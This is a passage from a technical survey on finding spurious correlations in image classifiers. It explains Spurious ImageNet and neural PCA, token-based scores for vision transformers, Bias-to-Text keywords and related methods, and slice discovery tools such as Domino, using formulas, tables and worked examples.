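The components came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of the 128 components with the most variance in a class, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it in 200 small steps to raise the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose resulting images received the highest probability for the class from the network. The feature attack in Salient ImageNet starts from a photograph that may already contain the cue, but anything recognisable in an image that started grey comes from the network. If such an image shows a feeder and no bird, and the network gives hummingbird a high probability, the feeder is probably a harmful cue.

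A machine-learning researcher looked at the synthetic image, the five training photographs with the highest contribution from the component, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked the component as spurious only if the synthetic image mainly showed something that was not part of the object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, taking about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person rejected 15 of them, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second person checked only components that the first had marked, so this step could remove false alarms but not recover cues the first person had overlooked.

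### Collecting photographs of the cue alone

To build the Spurious ImageNet dataset, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of these components, each from a different class. For each class, they searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for images that at least two of four classifiers assigned to that class, and sorted them by the component's contribution. Two people then reviewed the top of each list and accepted a photograph only if both agreed it showed the cue and not the object. They collected 75 photographs per class, or 7,500 in total. Three of the four classifiers had ordinary training, so each photograph was misclassified by at least one of these three.

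Because of this selection, the dataset cannot be used to estimate how often an arbitrary picture of a feeder would fool a classifier. In a small check that gives some idea of this rate, Neuhaus and colleagues gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders without hummingbirds, canal-side buildings without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles, without using the component or any model's predictions to choose them. Their adversarially trained network predicted the absent object in six of the feeder photographs, eight of the canal-side photographs and seven of the flag photographs.

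The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen test photograph of the real object receives a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that ignores the cue should score close to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the probabilities do not separate the two sets. The adversarially trained network scored 0.279 for flagpoles, so it usually gave the flagpole class a higher probability for a photograph of a flag without a pole than for a test photograph of a flagpole.

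| Training data | Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC over 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B (transformer) | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ViT-B | 86.0% | 0.917 |
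| LAION-2B (images with texts) | ConvNeXt-L, CLIP training | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L, CLIP training | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Training data mattered more than architecture. ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 classes, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has a correct label for some of these photographs. The ConvNeXt-L's score fell from 0.943 to 0.910 after its final training on the 1,000-class version. Most of the other models that Neuhaus and colleagues compared this way also scored lower afterwards, although the two Swin transformers improved.

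The noise test suggested that transformers rely more on spurious regions than convolutional networks do, as Singla and colleagues reported, but the photographs show no clear difference. Both tests indicate that adversarial training increases this reliance. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that sensitivity to core regions falls further as training allows larger changes to the images, at least when the size of a change is measured by vector length. The adversarially trained network's low score in the table may be partly due to the selection of photographs, because that network was used to select them. But Singla and Feizi's adversarially trained network, which was not used in the selection, scored only 0.651.

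A classifier with a high AUC can also make frequent errors, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k training scored 0.93. It still labelled more than 70% of the photographs without a quill "quill", with slightly less confidence than when a quill was present. It gave all 75 photographs for "puck" that label. Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that the network had never learned what a puck is, since the puck in ImageNet's photographs is tiny or invisible and the hockey players fill the frame.

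### Why this is stronger evidence than added noise

If a classifier labels a photograph of an empty feeder "hummingbird", something in the picture other than a hummingbird must be enough to produce that label. Because the photograph is an ordinary one, the label cannot be a reaction to artificial noise. Other researchers have tried to get the same evidence without collecting photographs. *Corner Cases* fills in the area where the object was and records which classes a network still predicts, and *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) uses an image generator to make pictures that show only the cue.

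However, ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so a classifier limited to its 1,000 labels has to give an empty feeder one of them, and "hummingbird" is a reasonable guess. Networks trained with more classes score better, which suggests that missing labels explain some of the errors. The most convincing photographs are therefore those for which a correct label was available. In examples from Neuhaus and colleagues, four classifiers labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird" and a grasshopper among leaves "koala", although ImageNet has classes for both insects.

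A found photograph, unlike an edited image, has no matching version without the cue. People name the cue by looking at what the photographs share, and may name the wrong thing. Many of the photographs the search retrieved for the feeder component show red flowers, perhaps because parts of hummingbird feeders imitate flowers. The test also doesn't show how much the feeder matters when a hummingbird is plainly visible.

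A correction called SpuFix gives some evidence on whether the flagged components cause the errors. It subtracts their positive contributions from the class score and changes nothing else, so it needs no retraining but can only remove cues that somebody has already found. On the 30 unfiltered photographs, it reduced the number of wrong labels from 21 to 7. The network's mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points. To correct a different network, SpuFix looks for a direction in that network's features whose value rises and falls with that of the flagged component across the training images of the class. The AUC gains are smaller, from 0.803 to 0.819 for the ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet alone and from 0.910 to 0.913 for the version with ImageNet-21k training.

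### Koalas, indigo buntings and mountain bikes

Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes, including the hummingbird, the leopard and the tench, even though anglers appear in the tench photographs. The two methods may still have found different cues in the other 54 classes. The comparison favours neural PCA because Neuhaus and colleagues picked the 100 classes from their own findings. The extended Salient ImageNet has spurious features in 357 classes and neural PCA in 233, so at least 124 classes appear only on the Salient ImageNet list. Some of that difference is due to neural PCA's stricter definition of a harmful cue.

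Neuhaus and colleagues examined three of the disputed classes. For the koala, the synthetic image for the third component was full of leaves, and the component's heatmaps highlighted the eucalyptus and other plants around the animal. The third component for the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, showed twigs, and the first component for the mountain bike showed the surrounding forest. Workers on Salient ImageNet had judged all five features of each of these classes to be core.

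These examples come from two different networks, so some of the disagreement might arise only because the networks had learned different things. But Singla and Feizi's network also scored poorly on the koala photographs, as it did on those for hummingbirds and freight cars (where the cue is graffiti), so it relied on these cues and the search through its features had missed them.

Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to that same network, taking five units and five components per class. For the hummingbird, one of the components captured the feeder, but none of the units did. For the badger, three of the five units had the same five top photographs, so workers judged one pattern three times. For the groom, four units were nearly identical, yet workers labelled three of them spurious and one core by majority vote. The components for the groom picked out the bride, the ceiling lights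 and the trees. Neural PCA also produces duplicates, such as two components for the English foxhound that both respond to a white fence, but less often.

A class with no reported cue may therefore still have one, and the number of cues found so far is a lower limit. Estimating the total from the overlap between the lists would require the two methods to miss cues independently. But both use the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and rely on people to recognise a cue in heatmaps, so they are likely to miss the same things, such as lighting or blur.

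Later work tested models that answer questions about a picture in words. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4 to propose up to 32 cues per object and an object detector to find images with and without each one. On the same 100 ImageNet classes, GPT-4o-mini reported an absent object in 5.2% of the images with the strongest cue and 0.2% of those without it. The other four models did so roughly 10 to 24 times as often with the cue as without. These ratios are probably somewhat high, because Hosseini and colleagues picked the strongest cue using the same images they used to measure the error rates.

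A language model can propose only predictable associations. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) compared such proposals with image queries optimised to make a particular model report an object that a detector confirmed was absent. It used both to search a web-scale collection of images. For "dam", the written proposals led to four groups of misleading photographs, mostly of waterfalls and open water. The optimised queries led to ten, including cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. Across 380 objects and three models, the search found more than 950,000 misleading images. Augustin and colleagues say that even this search cannot cover every systematic error.

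### Removing patches from a vision transformer

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, April 2026) uses the bounding boxes that annotators had already drawn around the objects in ImageNet's validation images. It does not require anyone to interpret features.

The transformer in the study, ViT-B/16, cuts a picture into 196 squares and turns each into a token, a vector representing that square. It can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can drop a square instead of painting over it. With a convolutional network, the researcher has to fill the gap with pixels, which can mislead the network. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a partly masked panda "soccer ball", while transformers that received only the remaining squares still recognised the panda.

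Kang and colleagues remove one token at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. That fall, $\Delta_i$, is the influence of token *i*. They then compare the tokens outside the box with those inside it, by their averages and by their largest values:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i\,\in\,\text{outside}} \Delta_i}{\operatorname{mean}_{i\,\in\,\text{inside}} \Delta_i}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{i\,\in\,\text{outside}} \Delta_i}{\max_{i\,\in\,\text{inside}} \Delta_i}$$

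If the most influential square on the object lowers the probability by 0.04 and the most influential square elsewhere lowers it by 0.10, M-TSI is 2.5. Kang and colleagues treat any value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation.

Kang and colleagues tested three versions of the transformer. One learned from labelled images throughout. The other two, DINO and MAE, first learned without labels. DINO did so by training a student network to match a teacher, and MAE by reconstructing missing parts of images. The researchers left out 11,221 validation images in which the box covers nearly the whole image. The table gives mean scores for the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

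| Measure and images | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-TSI, all models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI, at least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| A-TSI, all models correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI, at least one model wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On the correctly classified images, DINO's scores are little more than half those of the other two. The three models share an architecture and were tested on the same images and boxes. A badly drawn box would therefore affect every model's score, which makes the comparison between models more trustworthy than any single value. But there is only one model of each kind, so the result may not extend to related training methods. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used noise and found that contrastive training, another way of learning without class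 labels, made networks *less* sensitive to the object relative to the background.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely less on spurious features in images they classify correctly. The M-TSI results support this, but the A-TSI results suggest the opposite for the supervised model and MAE.

Among correctly classified images, space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the three highest average M-TSI scores for every model, ranging from 2.56 to 4.99. Other methods support the results for space bar and puck. Workers on Salient ImageNet had judged all five features of the space bar to be spurious, and *UNBOX* (2026) found that typing scenes activate that class in vision transformers whether or not the key is visible. Puck is the class whose cue-only photographs in Spurious ImageNet all received the label.

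### What a bounding box gets wrong

Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found that some of the scores reflected real context effects, such as attention to the athletes in sports photographs, while others resulted from how the images were annotated. One box for "rapeseed" surrounds a whole field, but another surrounds only a few plants in a field, so most of the rapeseed in that image counts as spurious. Similarly, a box around the space bar leaves out the rest of the keyboard, although the other keys are core in nearly identical photographs labeled "typewriter keyboard".

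Small objects also raise M-TSI for a purely statistical reason. A ping-pong ball may occupy only one of the image's 196 tokens. If the influence values were scattered at random, the largest would fall outside the box 195 times out of 196, and the score would exceed 1. The supervised model's mean M-TSI on correctly classified images was 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 tokens and 0.51 when it covered more than 120. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that M-TSI detects spurious cues better when objects are small. Chance could produce the same pattern, although models probably do rely more on the surroundings of a tiny object.

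The method can miss a large cue because removing one square leaves many others with much the same information. If a forest fills a hundred squares, removing one may hardly change the probability. Removing the most influential token lowered the supervised model's confidence by 0.06 on average, while removing the top 20 lowered it by 0.20. The method is therefore better suited to compact cues such as watermarks, several of which it found in ImageNet, than to large ones such as the forest behind a mountain bike.

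Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the scores against known spurious correlations. On 4,375 images from 20 classes of Salient ImageNet, the scores and a version of the noise test agreed in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases on whether the model relied mainly on spurious regions, depending on the model and the measure. Two tests that each classify most images as unproblematic would often agree by chance.

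Kang and colleagues found that replacing the boxes with outlines that follow the object's shape made little difference, changing most scores by less than 0.05. With either method, everything inside the boundary counts as core, including a watermark printed across the object or a feeder that overlaps the bird.

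## Keyword explanations drawn from misclassified images

Heatmaps and bounding boxes show where a cue is in an image, so they are little help with cues such as gender that have no region of their own. Words can describe a cue whether or not it has a specific location. Bias-to-Text (Kim et al., CVPR 2024) uses a captioning model to describe the images of one class that a classifier gets wrong, then looks for words that fit these images better than the images the classifier gets right. It needs only the images, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions, so researchers can use it without access to the model's weights or activations.

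### From captions to scored keywords

ClipCap writes one caption for each misclassified image. The program joins the captions for each class into one text and extracts keywords from it with YAKE, which needs no training data. YAKE scores words using statistics from the text itself, such as how often a word occurs and how many sentences it appears in. It can also return short phrases such as "tree branch".

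Many of these words have nothing to do with the errors. If every photograph shows a bird, "bird" will rank high for the misclassified waterbirds, but it would rank just as high for the correctly classified ones. Kim and colleagues therefore go back to the images and use CLIP to measure how well each candidate word fits them. For a word $a$, with $W$ the misclassified images of the class and $C$ the correctly classified ones, the score is

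$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} \mathrm{sim}(x,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathrm{sim}(x,a)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the word. Suppose a classifier fails to recognise three blond people, whose portraits have similarities of 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24 to the word "man". It recognises four others, whose portraits have similarities of 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19. The averages are 0.25 and 0.20, so "man" scores 0.05. The table adds two more invented words.

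| Candidate word | Mean similarity, misclassified | Mean similarity, correctly classified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| hair | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| portrait | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.01 |

Of the three words, only "man" is a bias keyword here. Scoring the images works better than counting words in captions because a caption covers only a few things. If "beach" appears in the captions of half the beach photographs, CLIP can still match the word to the other half. But a word that appears in none of the captions doesn't get a score.

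The score is only a difference between two averages, and it is noisy for a class with few errors. Suppose the classifier gets ten of an ImageNet class's 50 validation images wrong, and the similarity to a given word typically varies by 0.02 from image to image. The score of a word unrelated to the errors will then typically differ from zero by about 0.007. Among 20 such words with independent scores, the chance that at least one scores above 0.014 is more than one in three. A short list of positive scores from a small class will therefore often include a word that scored high by chance.

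### Words for the group that fails

For blond people in CelebA, the method returns "man" because the classifier has come to associate blond hair with women and so misclassifies blond men. The keyword describes the misclassified images, not a feature that the classifier takes as a sign of blond hair. Similarly, the keywords for misclassified waterbirds in Waterbirds include "bamboo" and "forest", although the classifier associates waterbirds with water.

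In a task with two classes and a cue with two values, a reader can take the opposite of the keyword to find the cue for the correct class. This is harder with ImageNet, where Kim and colleagues found that "flower" was a keyword for ants misclassified as bees. Flowers often appear in photographs of bees, so the keyword names a cue that the classifier associates with the class it wrongly predicts. "Man" can be read the same way, as a cue for "not blond". So to interpret a keyword, the developer has to check which class the classifier wrongly predicted.

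Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world, at very different income levels. The method returned the keyword "cave" for its misclassified wardrobes, presumably because the captioner was describing dark, bare rooms. The keyword identifies a real group of failures, but it does not show whether the classifier associates wardrobes with white walls, bright light or tidy bedrooms.

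Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) object in *BiasEdit* that finding the opposite of a bias is not the same as finding the bias. In *Say My Name*, Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) changed the procedure to name the favoured cue directly. They group images by the classifier's label, not the true label. For the label "blond", they combine a few typical images that the classifier labelled correctly with the images it wrongly labelled "blond", since whatever the two sets share may be what the classifier responds to. A large captioning model describes these images, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector. They average the vectors for the label, giving the correct and the incorrect images equal weight, and subtract the average over all labels to remove what all the images have in common, such as a face. They then rank words from the captions by their similarity to the remaining vector.

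On CelebA, the method ranked "woman" first for "blond", with a similarity of 0.49, and also returned "makeup" and "lipstick". For "not blond", the top keyword was a word for a man. On Waterbirds, it returned "tree" and "forest" for landbirds and "sea" and "ocean" for waterbirds. The keywords can also be a sign that no bias is involved. A ResNet-50 often confused nails with mushrooms, but the keywords for "nail" included "metal" and "rusted", which describe nails. After looking at the pictures, Ciranni and colleagues attributed the confusion to shape, since both objects have a rounded top on a thin stem.

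Their ranking compares words only with captions, not with the images, so it depends on the captioner even more than Bias-to-Text does. "Makeup" and "lipstick" also show how hard it is to separate cues that occur together. The classifier might respond to any of these cues, and a list of words cannot show which.

### How stable the keywords are

The keywords for Waterbirds are the easiest to check. "Bamboo" and "forest" match the two kinds of land background that the dataset's makers used, and they are more specific than the official label, "land". Kim and colleagues also ran the method on two altered versions of ImageNet, one of drawings and other renditions and one of artificially corrupted photographs, and identified the kind of change in each.

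They repeated the analysis with five captioning models and four scoring models, and report that the main keywords remained. This makes it unlikely that "man" or "bamboo" is a quirk of ClipCap or of one version of CLIP. This consistency is weaker evidence about what the method misses, because all five captioning models learned from text people wrote to go with pictures and are likely to leave out the same things, such as lighting or camera angle.

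### The correlation of −0.95

To show that the score picks out real failures, Kim and colleagues compared it with subgroup accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the images of a class that match the keyword. The correlation was −0.95, so keywords with higher scores tended to have lower accuracy. Both figures come from the same images and the same correct and incorrect predictions, and much of the relationship follows from arithmetic, so the correlation is not independent confirmation.

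Suppose that CLIP works perfectly, and that the similarity to a word is higher by a fixed amount $\delta$ whenever the image shows the thing the word names. Let $q$ be the share of the class's images that show it, $A$ the classifier's accuracy on those images, and $\bar A$ its accuracy on the whole class. The score is then $\delta$ times the difference between how common the thing is among the errors and how common it is among the correct answers:

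$$s = \delta\left(\frac{q(1-A)}{1-\bar A} - \frac{qA}{\bar A}\right) = \frac{\delta\, q\,(\bar A - A)}{\bar A\,(1-\bar A)}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 80% of 1,000 portraits of blond people right, but only 40% of the 100 portraits that show men. Men then appear in 60 of its 200 errors (30%) and 40 of its 800 correct answers (5%). If $\delta$ is 0.05, the score of "man" is 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.0125, which matches the result of the formula.

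For a given class, the only part of the last expression that depends on the classifier's accuracy on the subgroup is $\bar A - A$. The score is positive exactly when the classifier is less accurate on the subgroup than on the class as a whole, and for words with equal $\delta$ and $q$ the correlation with subgroup accuracy is exactly −1. With real images the correlation is weaker, because some things are rarer than others and CLIP recognises some words better than others. So we should expect a strongly negative correlation if the method computes what it is meant to. Finding one is a reasonable check that CLIP's noise does not hide the signal, but it provides little further evidence that the keywords are biases.

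If CLIP similarity also decides which images match the word, CLIP's mistakes affect both the word's score and the accuracy measured on those images. Suppose CLIP rates anyone with short hair as similar to "man", and the classifier fails on blond people with short hair of either sex. "Man" would get a high score and the classifier would have low accuracy on the images matching it, so the correlation would look strong even though the word was wrong.

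A test that avoids this needs groups that don't depend on a captioner or CLIP. Ciranni and colleagues used the labels that came with the datasets. Their CelebA model correctly classified 92.8% of the test images that fit the pattern it had learned and 68.1% of those that broke it. On Waterbirds, the figures were 95.7% and 47.1%. This method works only for biases that somebody has already labelled, and no such labels exist for flowers around ants or cave-like rooms around wardrobes. The next step for these would be an experiment, such as editing flowers into pictures of ants on bare ground and counting how many predictions change to "bee".

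### Retraining with groups named by keywords

Kim and colleagues also tested the keywords by using them to repair a classifier. They trained it with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced alongside Waterbirds. This method divides the training images into groups and puts the most weight on whichever group currently has the highest error. Normally, someone has to label every training image with its group. Kim and colleagues instead used CLIP to assign the groups, based on which of several phrases built from the keywords fitted each image best.

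The retrained models reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on CelebA and 90.7% on Waterbirds. The same training with the true group labels reached 90.0% and 89.9%. The differences are within the stated errors, so the keywords did as well as the labels, but not measurably better. This is a stronger result than the correlation because the dataset makers' own labels define the test groups. CLIP must have sorted the training images into nearly the right groups for the retraining to work this well.

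But the result depends only on the bias that the test measures. The CelebA groups are defined only by hair colour and gender, so a method that found "man" and missed ten other biases would score the same as one that found all eleven. Wang and colleagues' visual comparison of CelebA portraits suggested a bias related to race. If that bias is real, a classifier could reach 90% on the worst of the four groups and still have it. Repairing one bias can at most show that the method found that bias. Kim and colleagues also used the keywords to write better prompts for CLIP and to compare classifiers, and the same limit applies to those uses.

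### Keywords when exceptions are rare

The method starts from misclassified images, so it needs counterexamples, which are images that break the dataset's pattern. Seo and colleagues measured how its output changes as counterexamples become scarce. They ran it on Waterbirds and on BFFHQ, a set of portraits in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. They tested each dataset with 5%, 1% and no counterexamples. The table lists the keywords they report.

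| Exceptions | Young faces | Old faces | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | man, beard, long | woman, graduate, black | beach, water, dock | pond, tree, branch |
| 1% | man, camera, glasses | hat, teacher, clown | water, person, flying | woods, pond, field |
| None | glasses, long day, day of work | jugglings, flower, long beard | flies, city, park | pond, woods, tree branch |

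With 5% exceptions, the keywords for the portraits correctly identify the bias for both classes. With 1%, "man" still appears for the young faces, but no keyword for the old faces clearly indicates women. With no exceptions, the lists are mostly noise. The only gender-related keyword is "long beard", which describes the typical old face in this dataset, not an exception.

The keyword lists for birds are more robust. "Woods" and "tree branch" remain for waterbirds even when none of them is pictured over land, perhaps because some of the water pictures show trees along the shore and the classifier misclassifies those. This would also explain why "pond" appears for waterbirds at every level, although a classifier that relies on water should do well on ponds. A bias can thus cause some errors even in data without a clean counterexample, if the cue is stronger in some pictures than in others.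 Gender is a less variable cue in portraits.

Seo and colleagues propose a method that avoids the problem by ignoring errors. A vision-language model lists what is in every training image, and the program counts how often each word goes with each class. It keeps the words that make a class more likely, then picks the one with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much knowing whether the word applies reduces uncertainty about the class. Using mutual information screens out rare words. If snow appears in only one picture, the word "snow" predicts that picture's class perfectly but gives almost no information about the classes of the others. The method returned "woman" for young faces and "man" for old faces at all three levels. In a version of CelebA rearranged so that smiling went with being both female and young, it found both biases.

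These results are consistent because a correlation of 95% or more shows up clearly in a count. But the count doesn't involve the classifier. It would return the same words for a model that ignores gender completely, and would list colour as a bias of Bell and colleagues' digit model that received its images in greyscale. Seo and colleagues describe their results as more valid and reliable than those of Bias-to-Text. Their results are more reliable as a description of the dataset, but the output of Bias-to-Text, though noisy, depends on what a particular classifier gets wrong.

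*MAVias* (Sarridis, 2025) also starts from words for the contents of each image, and uses a language model to identify which are irrelevant to the class. For a photograph of a dog, the candidate words include "driveway", "leash" and "pavement". Training then discourages the classifier from using whatever the irrelevant words describe. This automates the judgement about what is unwanted, which a user of Bias-to-Text makes by reading the list. As a method of discovery, however, it has the same gap as counting, because it can flag a leash as a possible bias whether or not any classifier uses it.

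### Wrong labels and weak captions

A high score can also come from labeling errors in the dataset. Some ImageNet photographs labeled "fly" show bees. When a classifier correctly predicts "bee", the prediction is counted as a mistake, and "bee" becomes a keyword for misclassified flies. The keyword scores high because these images do contain bees, but it doesn't reveal a bias in the classifier, and retraining the classifier to call these insects flies would make it worse. Someone has to look at the images to tell this case from a real bias, such as "flower" for ants, because the keyword list doesn't distinguish them.

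Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also weak in specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging, where general captioning models describe images poorly. A captioner trained on ordinary web images may describe a chest X-ray only as an X-ray of a chest. If every caption is the same, no keyword can separate the errors from the correct answers. They present the tool as an aid to human judgement. It shortens the list of things to investigate, and someone who knows the field makes the decision.

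*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) replaces captions with text that experts have already written. Its main medical example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube into the chest. The tube appears in many X-rays of patients with the condition, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Such a classifier would fail on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

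The method first learns a mapping from the classifier's activations to the space of a CLIP-like model trained on chest X-rays. It averages the mapped activations of the correctly classified images of a class, subtracts the average of the misclassified ones, and retrieves the 100 sentences from a collection of radiology reports that lie closest to this difference. The reports need not belong to the images, and in this experiment the two came from different collections. For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences repeatedly mentioned chest tubes. The language model GPT-4o then uses the sentences to propose possible biases. The program tests each one by checking whether the error rate among images of the class that seem to lack the proposed feature is at least 10% above the error rate for the whole class.

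Because the method subtracts incorrect from correct, its sentences describe what the classifier does well on, while Bias-to-Text keywords describe what it gets wrong. For landbirds, Ghosh and colleagues repeatedly retrieved sentences about birds in a bamboo forest. Bias-to-Text found the same bias through the keyword "bamboo", which came from misclassified waterbirds.

Ghosh and colleagues also argue that single words are too limited. They built a set of images in which one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, while the other class had the boxes in random positions. The words "yellow", "red" and "box" fit every image equally well, so a list of keywords would not distinguish the classes. Sentences preserve the relation between the boxes, and the language model identified it. On medical images, they report a 50% improvement over Domino and Facts, two methods that cluster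 a classifier's mistakes, in how many of the ten images ranked highest for a group belong to it. They did not include Bias-to-Text in that comparison, so the evidence that sentences work better than keywords comes from the examples.

Expert text also has gaps. For example, a radiologist has no reason to mention the metal token that revealed the hospital in the pneumonia case. Ghosh and colleagues partly address this by also giving the language model other records, such as the patient's age, the angle of the X-ray and technical entries in the image file. They found biases related to how the files encode brightness, which no description of the picture would include.

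### Word-based discovery without a right answer

Bias-to-Text needs misclassified images, which some uses of vision-language models don't produce. When someone searches a photo collection for "person", every picture of a person is a correct result, but the model may consistently rank some people above others. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends keyword discovery to this case. A captioning model describes every image in the collection, and a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions and merges synonyms. The program then compares each term's frequency among the images ranked highest in the search with its frequency in the whole collection. In a search for "person" in FairFace, a set of portraits, the model AIMv2 ranked Asian and smiling people too high. Captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top results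 than overall, and those mentioning smiling were 12.3 points more common.

A captioner with biases of its own might seem to spoil the comparison. Parent and colleagues show that under one assumption it does not. Let the captioner mention a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that do not. The expected difference in the captions is then

$$\Delta_{\text{captions}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

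Suppose 30% of all faces and 50% of the top results are smiling, and the captioner mentions a smile for 60% of smiling faces and 5% of the others. Smiles then appear in 21.5% of all captions and 32.5% of those for the top results. The true difference of 20 points shrinks to 11 but keeps its sign. This assumes that the captioner's two rates, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are the same for the top results as for the rest. If the model ranks large, sharp faces highest and the captioner detects smiles more easily on such faces, the sign can flip. For example, suppose 30% of the top faces and 40% of all faces are smiling. A captioner that detects 80% of the smiles among the top faces and 40% of those among all faces would correctly mention smiles in 24% of the top captions and 16% of all captions.

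A second set of portraits provides the best evidence that the findings concern the model. Parent and colleagues could check 15 of the FairFace associations there, and 14 had the same sign, although some were much smaller. The exception was smiling, which one version of CLIP ranked low in FairFace and slightly high in the second set.

Parent and colleagues' test on Waterbirds is less informative. They found that "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" were frequent terms in the captions of the test images, which shows that the captions mention backgrounds but not that any model links those backgrounds to a kind of bird. They also report that 16 of the terms predict which images rank in the top 5% by similarity to the query, with an average AUC of 0.93. The audited model produces both this ranking and the predictor's inputs, which are the similarities between the images and the terms. A high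 AUC therefore shows that the terms lie close to the query in the model's space, but not that an association is spurious. They leave it to people to decide whether an association is harmful.

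## Grouping a classifier's mistakes into coherent subsets

Bias-to-Text treats all the images of a class that a classifier gets wrong as one set. If the classifier fails on aeroplanes on water and on aeroplanes at dusk, the keywords for both problems end up in one list, and a word that fits only a few of the images scores low. Slice discovery methods first divide the images into groups, then describe each group.

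These methods look for error slices, which are groups of images that share a describable property and on which the model errs unusually often. It is easy to meet one of these conditions without the other. The 50 images with the highest error may have nothing in common, while the classifier may have no trouble with an easily described group such as "cats indoors". *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) identifies three common causes of error slices. The class may correlate with something else in the training data, the group may be rare there, or many of its labels may be wrong. Only the first cause points to a learned bias, so an error slice may not involve spurious features at all.

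### Domino's mixture model

Domino converts each validation image into a CLIP vector $z_i$ and combines it with the correct label $y_i$ and the classifier's prediction $\hat y_i$. It assumes that every image belongs to one of $k$ slices, and that each slice has its own region of CLIP space, its own mix of labels and its own mix of predictions. Domino then chooses these properties to make the observed data as probable as possible:

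$$\max \sum_{i} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, \big[P(y_i \mid S_j)\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Suppose two slices of equal size contain only waterbirds, and the classifier mistakes 10% of the birds in slice A for landbirds and 90% of those in slice B. It also mistakes the bird in a new picture for a landbird, but the picture looks twice as typical of A as of B. With $\gamma = 0$, only appearance counts, and the picture belongs to A with probability 67%. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights are 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for A and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for B, so the picture belongs to B with probability 82%.

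To name a slice, Domino averages the CLIP vectors of its images and subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class. It then searches a prepared collection of phrases for the one that best fits the difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known weak group. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On correlation slices, however, a baseline that sorted images only by label and prediction did better than the mixture model. This is probably because, when a classifier relies on the background, most of the waterbirds it calls landbirds are waterbirds on land, and clustering them further can only split up the group.

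### One failure direction per class

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) uses a flat boundary instead of clusters. For each class, it trains a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict from an image's CLIP vector whether the original model classified the image correctly. The direction perpendicular to the SVM's boundary is the failure direction. Images far from the boundary on the incorrect side are typical failures, and those far out on the other side are typical successes. If the errors have nothing in common, the SVM does little better than chance on new images, so its accuracy on them measures how consistent the failure is.

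The method treats captions in a similar way. It subtracts the vector for "a photo of a person" from the vector for "a photo of a person with a moustache", which leaves a vector that roughly represents the moustache. It then checks how closely this vector aligns with the failure direction.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on a version of CelebA in which they had strengthened the correlation between age and gender. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as errors.

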